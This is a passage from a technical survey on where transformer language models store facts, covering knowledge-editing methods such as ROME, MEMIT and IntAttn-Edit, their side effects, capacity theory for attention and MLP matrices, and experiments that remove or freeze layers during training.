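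Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. Suppose MLPs in layers 16 to 20 raise the final score of "Seattle" by 4, and an edit to layer 6 raises the score of "Paris" by 9. The model will now answer "Paris", even though the weights in layers 16 to 20 haven't changed. An early edit could also alter the subject's vector so that those later MLPs no longer respond to it, again without changing their weights. Hase and colleagues summarise the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also note a difficulty with it. Transformers perform much worse when their layers are reordered, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream.

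Hase and colleagues still think that tracing shows where the model's activations carry a fact. They edited only MLPs, so their results don't show whether attention stores facts. But the results do remove one argument for the MLP account. If an edit to layer 6 can change a fact that the model recalls in layer 17, an edit to an MLP might also change a fact stored in an attention layer.

Wang and Veitch found the same problem inside attention layers, for truthfulness instead of single facts. An earlier method had identified 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, as representing truthfulness. Adding a simple steering vector to those heads made the model more truthful, while adding one to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. With the best possible edits, however, the chosen heads had almost no advantage over random ones. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 heads one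 at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as retraining the model's attention output matrices. A weak editing method can therefore make a location look special. It can also make one look useless, which may have happened with Meng and colleagues' attention edit.

### Applying the formula to attention

Nothing in ROME's derivation is particular to MLPs. It needs a matrix, a key that enters it and a value that should come out. An attention layer also ends in a matrix multiplication:

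attention output = W_O z

Here z is the concatenated output of all the heads, where each head's output is an attention-weighted sum of the vectors produced by W_V. Replacing k with z and W with W_O in the same formula inserts a fact into the attention layer.

Liu and colleagues did this in IntAttn-Edit, the method they built after finding early attention effects in Qwen2.5-7B. They started from MEMIT, a successor to ROME that inserts many facts at once. MEMIT no longer requires each new pair to fit exactly. With new keys K₁, new values V₁ and a sample of old keys K₀, its change to a matrix is

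Δ = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT spreads the required change over several MLP layers. IntAttn-Edit computes one such change for the MLPs and another for the attention output matrices. It then scales the MLP change by 1 − α and the attention change by α, where α is attention's share of the total tracing effect. α was 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B. In Qwen, Liu and colleagues edited the MLPs in layers 4 to 8 and attention in layers 2 to 4.

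The table compares the percentage of successful edits after 500 edits on two standard test sets:

| Model and test set | MEMIT (MLPs only) | IntAttn-Edit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 91.06 | 92.10 | 1.04 |
| Mistral-7B, ZsRE | 83.58 | 86.15 | 2.57 |
| Mistral-7B, WikiData | 72.16 | 77.81 | 5.65 |

Adding attention helped in all three cases, but IntAttn-Edit also changes more matrices than MEMIT. A fair test would let MEMIT edit a few extra MLP layers, so that both methods had the same number of adjustable weights. Liu and colleagues report that edit success peaks at moderate values of α and declines when attention receives a larger share. One would expect this if both kinds of layer held part of each fact, but also if editing two kinds of layer simply worked better than editing one.

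The results across models give little support to the explanation that MLP-only edits leave outdated knowledge in attention. If that explanation were right, the gain from also editing attention should be larger in Qwen, where tracing attributed three times as large a share to attention as in Mistral. On ZsRE the gain was smaller in Qwen, although Qwen also had less room to improve.

Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025), in *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, added attention in another way. Their method, MEMAT, first uses MEMIT to insert facts into the MLPs of a 7-billion-weight model. It then trains a small classifier on each attention head's output to find the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguish statements of the new facts from statements of the old ones. Finally, it learns a fixed correction vector for each of these heads and adds it to the head's output for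 every prompt.

After 1,000 edits in Catalan, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 88.3% of Catalan paraphrases with MEMIT and 89.6% with MEMAT. The methods differed more in the gap between the two answers' probabilities, which was 40.4 percentage points with MEMIT and 47.9 with MEMAT.

Tamayo and colleagues then ran a control that the IntAttn-Edit comparison lacks. They learned the corrections on one set of facts and applied them to a model edited with a different set. The difference in probability on paraphrases was 51.1 points, higher than with corrections learned on the edited facts. The corrections therefore can't contain the edited facts. They seem to make the model more likely to use what MEMIT wrote into the MLPs, which fits the idea that attention moves information better than the idea that it stores facts.

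### What an edit changes inside the model

Friedman and Song compared attribution graphs of Gemma-2-2B before and after MEMIT edits to its MLPs in layers 3 to 10. For each pair of graphs, they used the same prompt and replaced the MLPs with a transcoder trained on the unedited model. They then recorded which features appeared or disappeared after the edit.

In the main example, the edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. New features appeared at the last subject token in layers 7 to 10, which are among the layers the edit changed, and at the final token in later layers. The features that disappeared were mostly at the final token in layers 15 to 25, with some at the words "in the". One of the strongest had responded to text about the Grand Palais in Paris. The new features included ones for Roman antiquity, Roman mythology and the papacy, so the edit brought in associations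 with Rome as well as its name. In two other closely examined edits, features appeared and disappeared in the same places.

The edit changed no weights above layer 10. The Paris features in layers 15 to 25 must therefore have stopped activating because their input changed, and the weights that produced them are still in the model. This is direct evidence of overriding, at least for the last stages of recall. The new features at the subject are weak evidence of where Gemma stored the original fact, because they are in the layers that MEMIT was set to edit. Some of them may not concern the fact at all, since one feature at the subject position appeared in 12 of 25 unrelated edits.

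The comparison also has technical limits. Across 500 edits, 94% of the features in the average edited graph counted as new. Only 14% remained after Friedman and Song discarded changes no larger than those on prompts about neighbouring subjects. To check that the selected features affect the model's answer, they activated the top 5% of the new ones in the unedited model. This raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen for their overall influence. Their selection was no better than this simpler one at suppressing the old answer. The transcoder also described the model less accurately after an edit, mainly on prompts about the edited fact. Like other transcoder graphs, these would not show a fact held in attention as a feature.

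### What edits fail to carry over

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* notes that researchers have traditionally checked whether an edit works on its own prompt, whether it works on paraphrases, and whether unrelated answers stay the same. An edit can pass all three tests and still leave the model different from one that learned the new fact in training.

Editing one fact about a subject can make the model answer other questions about that subject wrongly. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) made single edits to GPT-J, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to New York, and then asked about something else, such as the tower's colour. The model preferred the true answer to the edited one in 79.7% of cases before the edit, but in only 11.9% after a ROME edit and 17.4% after a MEMIT edit. The edited model tended to answer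 "New York" even when asked for the colour. The score on the usual test, which uses neighbouring subjects, fell only from 82.4% to 79.5%, so that test almost completely missed the problem.

On the standard account, later attention selects only the attribute relevant to the question. The vector that ROME writes pushes the model towards the new answer whatever the question, so it evidently does not behave like one attribute among many. Wang and colleagues traced part of this failure to some attention heads that, after the edit, attended too strongly from the last token of the prompt to the edited subject. When they restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% on one of their two tests and by 90% on the other.

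Edits can also damage what the model knows about other subjects. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings. Each fact specified which entity lay a few steps from another. The model's internal vectors formed the same ring structure, which let it work out facts it had not seen in training. A ROME edit to one fact distorted the vectors of many other entities, and the distortion was greater when the edit moved an entity farther. Nishi and colleagues found similar distortions in pretrained Llama models after editing facts about the days of the week. The overlapping key in the 2×2 example shows how such damage can begin, though in a full model it also spreads through later layers.

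An edited model often fails to apply the consequences of the new fact. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. Researchers call success on such questions portability. With 500 ZsRE edits to Qwen2.5-7B, IntAttn-Edit succeeded on 92.1% of the edits but scored only 56.3% on portability, while MEMIT scored 54.7% on portability. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) presents MCircKE, an editing method for questions that need several steps. After an edit to the first step, the median rank of the new intermediate answer (Paris, in our example) improved from 1,072 to 34 when the researchers read the final layer through the unembedding. This is a large change, but 33 other tokens still typically ranked above the answer that the next step depends on.

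Edits also carry over only partly from one language to another. When Tamayo and colleagues inserted 1,000 facts in Catalan with MEMIT, the probability of the new answer exceeded that of the old one by an average of 67.0 points in Catalan, but only 31.9 points in English. The loss was greatest when the subject's name had different tokens in the two languages. MEMIT computes its key at the last token of the name, so different tokens may produce a key that does not match the one used for the edit. By the usual, lenient measure of success, 88.8% of the edits still succeeded in English, because the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one.

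Making many edits causes further problems. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B, ROME's success rate was 5.1% after 100 edits and 1.3% after 500, and almost none of the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. ROME's designers intended it for single edits, so this is a harsh test. But the success rate of AlphaEdit, a method built for repeated editing, also fell from 85.1% to 57.5%. Even IntAttn-Edit preserved only about 34% of answers to unrelated questions.

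Liang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for part of this decline. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that have no overlap with the keys it wants to protect, so that ΔK₀ = 0. Every new set of protected keys removes some of those directions. Suppose keys have four dimensions, and two subject areas each use two of them. Either area alone leaves two directions free for new edits. If the areas use the same two dimensions, both directions stay free, but if they use different ones, none is left. Liang and colleagues measure the conflict between areas i and j as

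conflict = 1 − (free directions shared by i and j) / (the smaller of their two numbers of free directions)

This is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The paper's method, Mu-Edit, orders edits to keep conflicts between successive areas low, and relaxes some of the protection when ordering isn't enough. The limit the paper describes applies to any matrix edited this way, including W_O.

### What a successful edit proves

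A successful edit shows that the changed weights can hold a new association and that the rest of the model can use it. ROME's results on paraphrases establish this for middle-layer MLPs in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They also support the tracing result that later layers depend on what MLPs write at the last subject token. But the edit would probably have worked whether or not those weights held the original fact, so its success doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

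The same standard applies to attention. IntAttn-Edit shows that part of an edit can be made in an attention output matrix, but this doesn't refute the strict claim that attention only moves information. The failure of Meng and colleagues' attention edit doesn't support that claim either, because a better method might have succeeded in the same layer.

The usual methods for erasing a fact have the same weakness as those for replacing one. To erase "Seattle", ROME searches for an MLP output that makes "Seattle" less likely. That output could simply cancel a "Seattle" signal from elsewhere in the model.

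A more informative edit would remove the old fact without adding a new one. Researchers could take the layer's current output for the Space Needle, Wk, subtract the part that points towards "Seattle", and use the result as v in ROME's formula. Because this edit doesn't search for a new vector, it would be much less likely to cancel a signal that other layers supply. If the model then lost the tower's location but kept its height and opening date, that would be good evidence that W had supplied the location. The same subtraction in W_O would provide a comparable test of attention. This method would require knowing which direction stands for "Seattle" in a middle layer, which vocabulary projection reveals only roughly. A second route to the same fact could also hide the loss.

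## What theory says each part can store

Looking for the Space Needle's location in W_O makes sense only if an attention matrix can store such a fact. Theorists study this by constructing weights by hand and calculating how many facts those weights can hold, regardless of whether ordinary training would produce them.

### A matrix as a memory

The simplest way to store facts in a matrix is to give each subject a key vector k_i and each answer a value vector v_i, and to add up one outer product per fact:

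W = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ

To look up a fact, one multiplies W by the subject's key and compares the result with every candidate answer:

score(j, i) = v_j · W k_i

The answer with the highest score wins, much as the unembedding ranks the possible next tokens.

For example, let the Space Needle have the key (1, 0) and Seattle the value (0, 1). Let the Eiffel Tower have the key (0.2, 1) and Paris the value (1, 0.2). The two keys overlap slightly, with a dot product of 0.2, and so do the two values. Adding the two outer products gives a matrix W with rows (0.2, 1) and (1.04, 0.2), which produces these scores:

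| Key | Seattle | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| Eiffel Tower | 0.41 | 1.12 |

Both lookups give the right answer, although W returns (0.2, 1.04) for the Space Needle instead of (0, 1). Seattle's score is 1.04 because the Eiffel Tower fact adds the product of two overlaps, 0.2 × 0.2. A third fact whose key and value also overlapped with the others by 0.2 would change each of these scores by only 0.04.

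A matrix can even hold more facts than it has rows. For example, a 2×2 matrix can hold one fact about each of three landmarks. The landmarks' keys are the three directions from the superposition example, which are 120 degrees apart, and each landmark's value is the next direction around the circle. The sum of the outer products is 1.5 times a rotation by 120 degrees, so every right answer scores 1.5 and every wrong one scores −0.75.

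### Why a d×d matrix holds about d² facts

In d dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√d. Almost every other stored fact adds a term of about 1/d to a given score, because the term is the product of a key overlap and a value overlap. These terms have random signs and partly cancel, so with n facts in the matrix they add up to about √n/d, while the right answer scores about 1.

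The right answer also has to beat the luckiest of the n − 1 wrong ones. The largest of n normally distributed random numbers is about √(2 log n) times their standard deviation, where log is the natural logarithm. Retrieval should therefore work as long as

√(2 log n) · √n / d < 1, or d² > 2n log n

So the number of facts grows almost in proportion to d², the number of weights. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that this rough calculation gives the exact threshold for large matrices with random keys and values. When d² is above the threshold, there is almost certainly a matrix that retrieves every fact, and when d² is below it, there is almost certainly none. They also proved that the plain sum of outer products works if d² exceeds 8n log n.

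This result depends on allowing vectors to overlap, because a d-dimensional space can fit only d mutually orthogonal keys. It also depends on the correct answer needing only to score highest. If W had to return arbitrary values exactly, it could store only about d facts, since its outputs for d independent keys determine all its other outputs.

For a 1,600 × 1,600 matrix (GPT-2 XL has a width of 1,600), the formula predicts a capacity of about 110,000 associations, or one per 23 weights. The plain sum is guaranteed to store about 31,000. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) reports simulations in which trained matrices stored far more than the plain sum, and somewhat more than the formula predicts at the sizes tested. The best matrices raise each right answer's score just above the highest wrong one, whereas the plain sum gives right answers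 scores that vary widely.

This argument doesn't depend on which kind of layer the matrix belongs to, but a head's narrow channel gives W_O W_V a low rank, which reduces its capacity. Giorlandino and colleagues calculated that capacity, measured as n log n / d², is 0.50 at full rank, about 0.46 at half rank and about 0.31 at quarter rank. A quarter-rank matrix, written as two thin factors like W_O and W_V, holds about 62% as many facts as a full-rank matrix with half as many weights. The narrow channel therefore limits how much one head can store without reducing how much it can store per weight.

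*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves a similar result for MLPs. An MLP with m neurons has 2md weights and can hold about md associations, again up to logarithmic factors. The construction uses the nonlinearity to raise overlaps to a higher power. An overlap of 0.2 becomes 0.008 when cubed, so other facts interfere much less, and the MLP can hold more facts as it gets wider.

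Neither kind of layer can do much better than this. Nichani and colleagues also proved that a model needs at least n log₂ M bits to store n facts, each with M equally likely answers, no matter how its weights are arranged. Researchers have also measured bits per parameter in trained language models and built MLPs specifically to store facts, and in both cases capacity grows roughly in line with the number of weights.

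### Recall with and without an MLP

A fact triple is harder to store than a pair, because the answer depends on the subject and the relation together. Nichani and colleagues designed a task with this dependence. Each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token among random noise tokens, followed by an end marker. A one-layer transformer has to find the two tokens and produce the answer.

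Let there be S subjects and R relations, and therefore SR facts. D is the largest number of different answers that any relation has, and C is the largest number of facts that share one answer. The model has width d, H heads of width d_h and, if it has an MLP, m neurons. With random embeddings, weights that answer every prompt correctly almost certainly exist if the model meets these conditions:

| | Attention only | Attention and MLP |
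|---|---|---|
| Model width | d ≳ max(R, D) | d ≳ 1 |
| Total width of the heads | H d_h ≳ S + R | H d_h ≳ S + R |
| MLP neurons | none | m ≳ C |
| MLP size | none | m d ≳ S R |

The sign ≳ leaves out constants and powers of logarithms. The attention-only column comes from Theorem 3 of the paper, and the other column comes from Theorem 4, which also assumes that the MLP's nonlinearity is a polynomial of high enough degree.

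In both constructions, the query-key matrices make each head attend only to its own group of subjects or relations and ignore the noise. In the construction with an MLP, the value-output matrices then copy the subject and relation vectors to the last position, and the MLP maps their sum to the answer. This matches the division of labour in the strict claim, except that the MLP acts at the last token, where the relation is already available, rather than at the subject.

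In the attention-only construction, the value-output matrices store the facts. A head that reads a subject promotes all the answers to questions about that subject, and a head that reads a relation promotes all the answers that fit the relation. The right answer is the only one that both heads promote, so it scores at least 1.6, while every other answer scores at most 1.4. These heads closely resemble the subject heads and relation heads that Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found in Pythia 2.8B.

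The attention-only case needs extra width because this method adds up lists. A subject's list has up to R answers and a relation's list has up to D. A head has to write a whole list as one vector, and if d is too small, the answers become hard to tell apart. An attention layer has 4 d H d_h weights, so this construction needs about 4(S + R) · max(R, D) of them. That is roughly proportional to the number of facts only when there are at least as many relations as answers to each relation, and no more relations than subjects.

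Suppose there are 10,000 subjects and 10 relations, making 100,000 facts, and each relation has 1,000 possible answers. Ignoring the constants and logarithms in the conditions, the attention-only construction needs about 40 million attention weights, or 400 per fact. The MLP construction would need about two MLP weights per fact, plus enough attention weights to find the subject and relation. With 1,000 relations instead of 10, the attention-only construction would need about four weights per fact.

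Real knowledge looks more like the case with few relations, since thousands of cities could complete "The Space Needle is in the city of". This may favour MLPs for storing facts, but only if attention has no better way to do it. Nichani and colleagues did not prove that every attention-only layer needs the extra width.

In most transformers, H d_h equals d, so under these conditions a layer as wide as GPT-2 XL's would cover at most about 1,600 subjects and relations combined. The conditions also hide large logarithmic factors. The one in the attention-only proof is at least the sixth power of the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 1.6 million for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The theorems therefore describe how capacity grows with size, but guarantee nothing about a model with GPT-2 XL's dimensions.

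Nichani and colleagues filled part of this gap by training one-layer transformers of many shapes. The number of facts the models could learn grew linearly with their total number of weights. On a set of 1,024 facts (32 subjects, 32 relations and 8 answers per relation), models with fewer MLP weights could still reach nearly 100% accuracy if they had more attention weights. Attention couldn't shrink below a certain size, as the condition on H d_h predicts. The researchers take this as evidence that a model can store facts in attention and the MLP at once, although accuracy alone does not show how each model divided them.

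### Measuring a database by its rank

The number of triples can overstate how much a layer has to store, since facts often follow patterns. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, proposes a measure that takes these patterns into account, and illustrates it with a database of eight triples:

| Subject | Born in | Lives in | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid | Singapore | Malaysia | |
| Bernard | Singapore | Singapore | |
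| Colin | Malaysia | Malaysia | |
| Malaysia | | | ringgit |
| Singapore | | | dollar |

One can write this database as a tensor, here a three-dimensional array with a 1 for each true triple and a 0 everywhere else. Its rank is the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to it, where a simple pattern is a product of one vector over subjects, one over relations and one over objects. Counting the different answers for each subject gives an upper bound of 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. The actual rank is 5, because these five patterns are enough:

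- (Astrid + Bernard) × (born in + lives in) × Singapore
- Colin × (born in + lives in) × Malaysia
- Astrid × lives in × (Malaysia − Singapore)
- Malaysia × currency × ringgit
- Singapore × currency × dollar

Bernard and Colin each live where they were born, so one pattern can cover two of their facts. The pattern Astrid shares with Bernard wrongly gives Singapore as her home, and a separate pattern corrects this. Four patterns would not be enough, because no subject's set of answers is a combination of the other four subjects' sets.

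Wong builds a similar tensor from the scores that an attention layer gives to each answer. For a layer of width d with H heads, Wong estimates that the tensor's rank is at least d + H d_vo, where d_vo is the width of each head's value-output channel. The estimate is unproven and rests on plausible assumptions about training. A natural guess is that a layer can memorise a database only if the rank of the layer's tensor is at least as high as that of the database's.

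Experiments on 3,947 pairs of tiny layers and small databases only partly support this. When the right answer only had to score highest, layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 memorised databases with a rank bound of 80. This is possible because a table of scores with a rank of just 2 can have a different winner in every row. For example, if any number of different points lie on a circle, each point's highest dot product is with itself. When Wong required the right answer to have a probability of at least 95%, layers could memorise only databases with one to two times their own rank.

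For a fixed number of weights, layers were more accurate when they had wider value-output matrices and narrower query-key matrices. This supports leaving query-key weights out of the baseline for the MLPs' share, which raises it to 80%. But wider query-key matrices also helped when the value-output matrices were very narrow, so query-key weights have some effect on storage.

### What one head can and cannot combine

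Wong also writes out a single head that answers all six questions about where the three people were born and live. The table shows how strongly it promotes each answer after reading each token:

| Token read | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

The head attends equally to the subject and the relation, so it averages their rows. For "Bernard lives in", it gives Malaysia a score of 1 and Singapore a score of 2. For "Astrid lives in", it gives Malaysia 1 and Singapore 0. Astrid's row is empty, but the head still answers both questions about her correctly because her answers are the defaults for the two relations. Projecting this head's weights onto the vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues did for GPT-2 XL, would therefore reveal nothing about Astrid.

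This method fails if we add a fourth person, David, who was born in Malaysia and lives in Singapore. Let the margin for a question be Singapore's score minus Malaysia's. Since the head only averages rows,

margin(Astrid born in) + margin(David lives in) = margin(Astrid lives in) + margin(David born in)

The left side has to be positive and the right side negative, so no choice of rows will work. The same contradiction rules out a linear lookup of athletes' sports from their first names and surnames. Nichani and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no answer fits more than one relation. In their task, Singapore as a birthplace and Singapore as a home would have to be different tokens.

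Attention can overcome this obstacle by using its query-key matrices to respond to the relation. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction with one head for each relation, in which answers can fit any number of relations. When the prompt contains a head's own relation, the head reads the subject. Otherwise it reads the relation token, from which its value matrix extracts nothing. The value matrix of a "born in" head therefore doesn't have to fit the answers for "lives in".

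In that construction, the heads copy facts that are already in the subject's embedding. One could also give each head a value-output matrix that works as an associative memory, mapping each subject to the answer for that head's relation. By the rank calculation above, a head of width d_h could hold about d · d_h such facts, up to logarithmic factors. No single part of a head can relate subject, relation and answer, but here the query-key matrices would handle the relation and the value-output matrix would map the subject to the answer. This would need a head for every relation, and the relation would have to reach the last position before the head retrieves the answer. Geva and colleagues observed that order in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

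### Facts held in the embeddings

The main result of Ravfogel and colleagues is that a model can store every fact outside both attention and MLPs. They let the embeddings be learned instead of random. Each subject's vector consists of R blocks, and each block contains a short code for the answer to one relation. With S subjects that are also the possible answers, they prove that two kinds of one-layer transformer can recall all SR facts:

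| | With an MLP | Without an MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Model width d | 6R log₂ S + 1 | 6R log₂ S + 6 log₂ R + 1 |
| Part that selects the block | MLP with about R log₂ S neurons per layer | R heads of width 6 log₂ S |

For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the widths are 1,153 and 1,177. The MLP in this construction has several layers of neurons and switches off every block except the one that matches the relation. In the attention-only version, each head cuts out its own block. Neither the MLP nor the heads contain information about any particular subject. The total number of weights is similar to that in earlier constructions, but most are in the embedding table.

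Trained models reached a similar solution. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a one-layer model with an MLP memorised all 65,536 facts at a width of 128 with learned embeddings, but needed a width of 512 with random, frozen ones. In another experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded a different set of random facts. The model recalled a substantial share of the new facts without retraining, so its MLP had learned a general way to select facts.

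Large language models can use embeddings this way only to a limited extent, because a name such as "Space Needle" has no embedding of its own. In five pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues tested how well a linear calculation could predict facts about a subject from its vectors. For facts about people, the average score out of 1 was 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. Later layers therefore add a good deal of information, which has to come from attention or MLP weights. Those layers may still arrange the information in the same way, so later heads or MLPs only need to select from it.

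### Memorising arbitrary sequences

Language models also have to remember continuations that don't fit into triples. Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, consider arbitrary token sequences, each with one correct next token. They prove that a single attention layer can memorise at least

H d_h + d

of these sequences, whatever their length. The best earlier guarantee was H(d_h − 1) + 1, and it applied only to sequences no longer than d. With GPT-2 XL's dimensions, the new bound is 3,200 and the old one 1,576.

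This is tiny for a layer with over 10 million weights, mainly because of the method of proof. Dana and colleagues choose query-key matrices that make the heads' outputs for different sequences linearly independent, then solve for an output matrix that maps each output exactly to its target vector. Requiring an exact match lowers the count, as it does for a single matrix.

Trained layers memorised many more sequences than the bound. With two-token inputs and a vocabulary of 50, the number of memorised sequences grew linearly with the number of heads and quadratically with head width, whereas the bound predicts only linear growth with width. Dana and colleagues suggest that wider heads can form more varied attention patterns. If so, query-key weights contribute to memory by making a head weight tokens differently in different sequences, and the baseline should not leave them out.

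Dana and colleagues also compared attention-only models with models that had one head, an MLP and the same total number of weights. The attention-only models memorised more. They attribute this to MLPs being harder to train, and still conclude that MLPs are generally the better store. This experiment doesn't show that, though it may be true of large, fully trained models.

### Where training puts the facts

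These constructions prove that attention weights can store facts, but they do not refute the strict claim, which is about what ordinary training does. A model with dozens of layers could store each fact in many places, and a proof that one arrangement works gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find it.

Mathematical results on training cover much simpler models. Nichani and colleagues analysed a single attention head without the softmax, using orthogonal embeddings and no MLP. They proved that gradient descent, in the limit of very small steps, eventually learns every fact. If subjects greatly outnumber relations, the model first learns to answer from the relation alone, so it might name a random country's capital when asked for France's. Gradient descent can therefore store facts in value-output weights, at least when the model has no MLP to store them in. *Learning to Recall with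 Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) analyses training in a similar model that has both attention and an MLP, with overlapping embeddings and a limited number of examples.

Some theoretical papers assume an answer. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, study prompts that give two examples of a relation, such as two people and their birthplaces, and then ask about a third person. They build an MLP by hand that stores every fact, keep it fixed, and train only part of the attention weights. They prove that attention learns to combine the two examples so that the MLP can supply the answer, and that the number of training examples this takes grows very slowly with the number of facts.

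The assumption is reasonable because the result concerns how a model learns to use stored facts. Given that assumption, though, the paper's division of labour between attention and MLP layers isn't evidence about where facts are stored. Huang and colleagues note that attention layers may also encode facts, and cite earlier theoretical work that places facts in an attention layer's value matrix instead.

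## Models trained with parts removed, frozen or swapped

Several groups have studied where facts are stored during training by training transformers without MLP layers, freezing some weights at their starting values, or swapping weights between two stages of training. Most used invented facts or random data so that they knew exactly how much there was to learn.

### Counting the bits a model has learned

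In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models from scratch on biographies of invented people. For each person, a program randomly picked a name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. The details other than the name have about 2.12 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so they amount to log₂(2.12 × 10¹⁴), or 47.6 bits, per person.

A model that is unsure of an answer may still have learned something about it. If D values are equally likely and the model gives the right one a probability of p, it has learned

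bits = log₂ D + log₂ p

There are 200 possible birth cities. A model that gives the right one a probability of 100% has learned 7.6 bits, and a model that gives it 50% has learned 6.6 bits. A model that gives all 200 the same probability has learned nothing. Allen-Zhu and Li add up these amounts for all the people and details, include a similar term for the names, and divide the total by the number of weights to get the model's bits per parameter.

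Their standard model is GPT-2 with rotary position encoding, in sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Depth and width made little difference, except that one-layer models did slightly worse.

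The models had learned more than fixed strings of text. The training text could word the same facts differently at each exposure, using 50 sentence templates for each detail. After extra training on questions about half of the people, the models could also answer questions about the other half.

Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the weights of trained models to 8 bits each, which hardly affected capacity. An 8-bit weight can't hold more than 8 bits of knowledge, so these models stored about a quarter of the theoretical maximum.

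### Training without MLP layers

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained two altered versions of GPT-2. One had MLPs with a quarter of their usual weights, and the other had no MLPs, only attention layers, embeddings and some minor weights. After 1,000 exposures, both versions still reached about 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that attention layers can also store knowledge, contrary to the usual belief.

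The per-parameter figure does not reflect how much smaller the altered models are. MLPs hold two thirds of a standard block's weights, so removing the MLP leaves a third of them. The table shows the effect for models with the depth and width of GPT-2 Small. The sizes include only about 2.5 million embedding weights, because Allen-Zhu and Li count only the tokens that appear in the biographies.

| Version | Weights | Capacity at 2 bits per weight |
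|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88 million | 176 million bits |
| MLPs a quarter of the usual size | 45 million | 90 million bits |
| No MLPs | 31 million | 62 million bits |

If we ignore the bits needed for names, the standard model could hold the details of about 3.7 million people, and the model without MLPs about 1.3 million. Removing the MLPs therefore reduces total capacity by about 65%. The MLPs also make up about 65% of the weights, so the claim that removing them does not reduce capacity is true only for capacity per weight.

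In the model without MLPs, most of the facts must be in the attention layers, since even at 8 bits per weight the embeddings would hold only 20 million of the 62 million bits it remembers. The query-key matrices probably hold some of these facts, because otherwise the value-output matrices would have to store everything outside the embeddings. That would take about 4 bits per weight, nearly twice the highest average in any standard model.

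But a model without MLPs must store its facts elsewhere, so its success does not refute the strict claim. The version with small MLPs is more informative because it has both kinds of layer. If its MLPs held all the facts, they would need to store more than 6 bits per weight, compared with about 3 in the standard model. This might be possible, since the limit for 8-bit weights is 8, but no model in the study came close to that density overall. It is much more likely that attention in this model stored some of the facts, even though MLPs were available.

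After only 100 exposures, using small MLPs still made no noticeable difference to bits per parameter, but removing the MLPs altogether reduced it by a factor of more than 1.5. This was the best result from three learning rates tried for the model without MLPs. A model with the GPT-2 Small shape would store about 88 million bits with MLPs and at most about 21 million without them. Because the gap in bits per parameter disappears by 1,000 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li interpret it as a difference in learning speed.

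Removing a part before training is also very different from removing it afterwards, because a model trained without the part can learn to work without it. Allen-Zhu and Li briefly describe an experiment in which they removed the last layer from trained models that were close to their capacity. The models could lose much more than the 1/L of their knowledge they would lose if it were spread evenly over L layers. A large loss after removing a layer may therefore overstate how much knowledge that layer stored.

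The same study supports the moderate claim more strongly for mixture-of-experts models. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each MLP with 32 smaller ones, giving each block 64d² MLP weights and 4d² attention weights. After 1,000 exposures, capacity per weight was only 1.3 times lower than in the standard model, or about 105d² bits per block, even though each token passed through only a small part of the network. At 8 bits per weight, attention could hold at most 32d² bits, so at least two thirds of the facts had to be stored outside attention.

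### Freezing one part of each layer

Removing a layer also removes the calculations it performs. A layer frozen with the random weights it had before training can still transform its input, but it can't learn any facts.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, compared a standard transformer with three restricted versions. The first has frozen MLPs. The second has frozen query and key matrices, so training can't directly adjust how its attention heads weight different positions. In the third, called MixiT, each position receives a mixture of the vectors at other positions, using random weights that are the same for every input.

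The memorisation task has 512² (262,144) pairs, each linking a key to a random number between 1 and 512. One answer is worth log₂ 512 = 9 bits, so the full set contains about 2.36 million bits. Dong and colleagues calculate

bits per parameter = (9 × 512² × accuracy) / trainable weights

| Model | Trainable weights | Accuracy | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 |
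| Frozen MLPs | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 |
| Frozen query and key matrices | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 |
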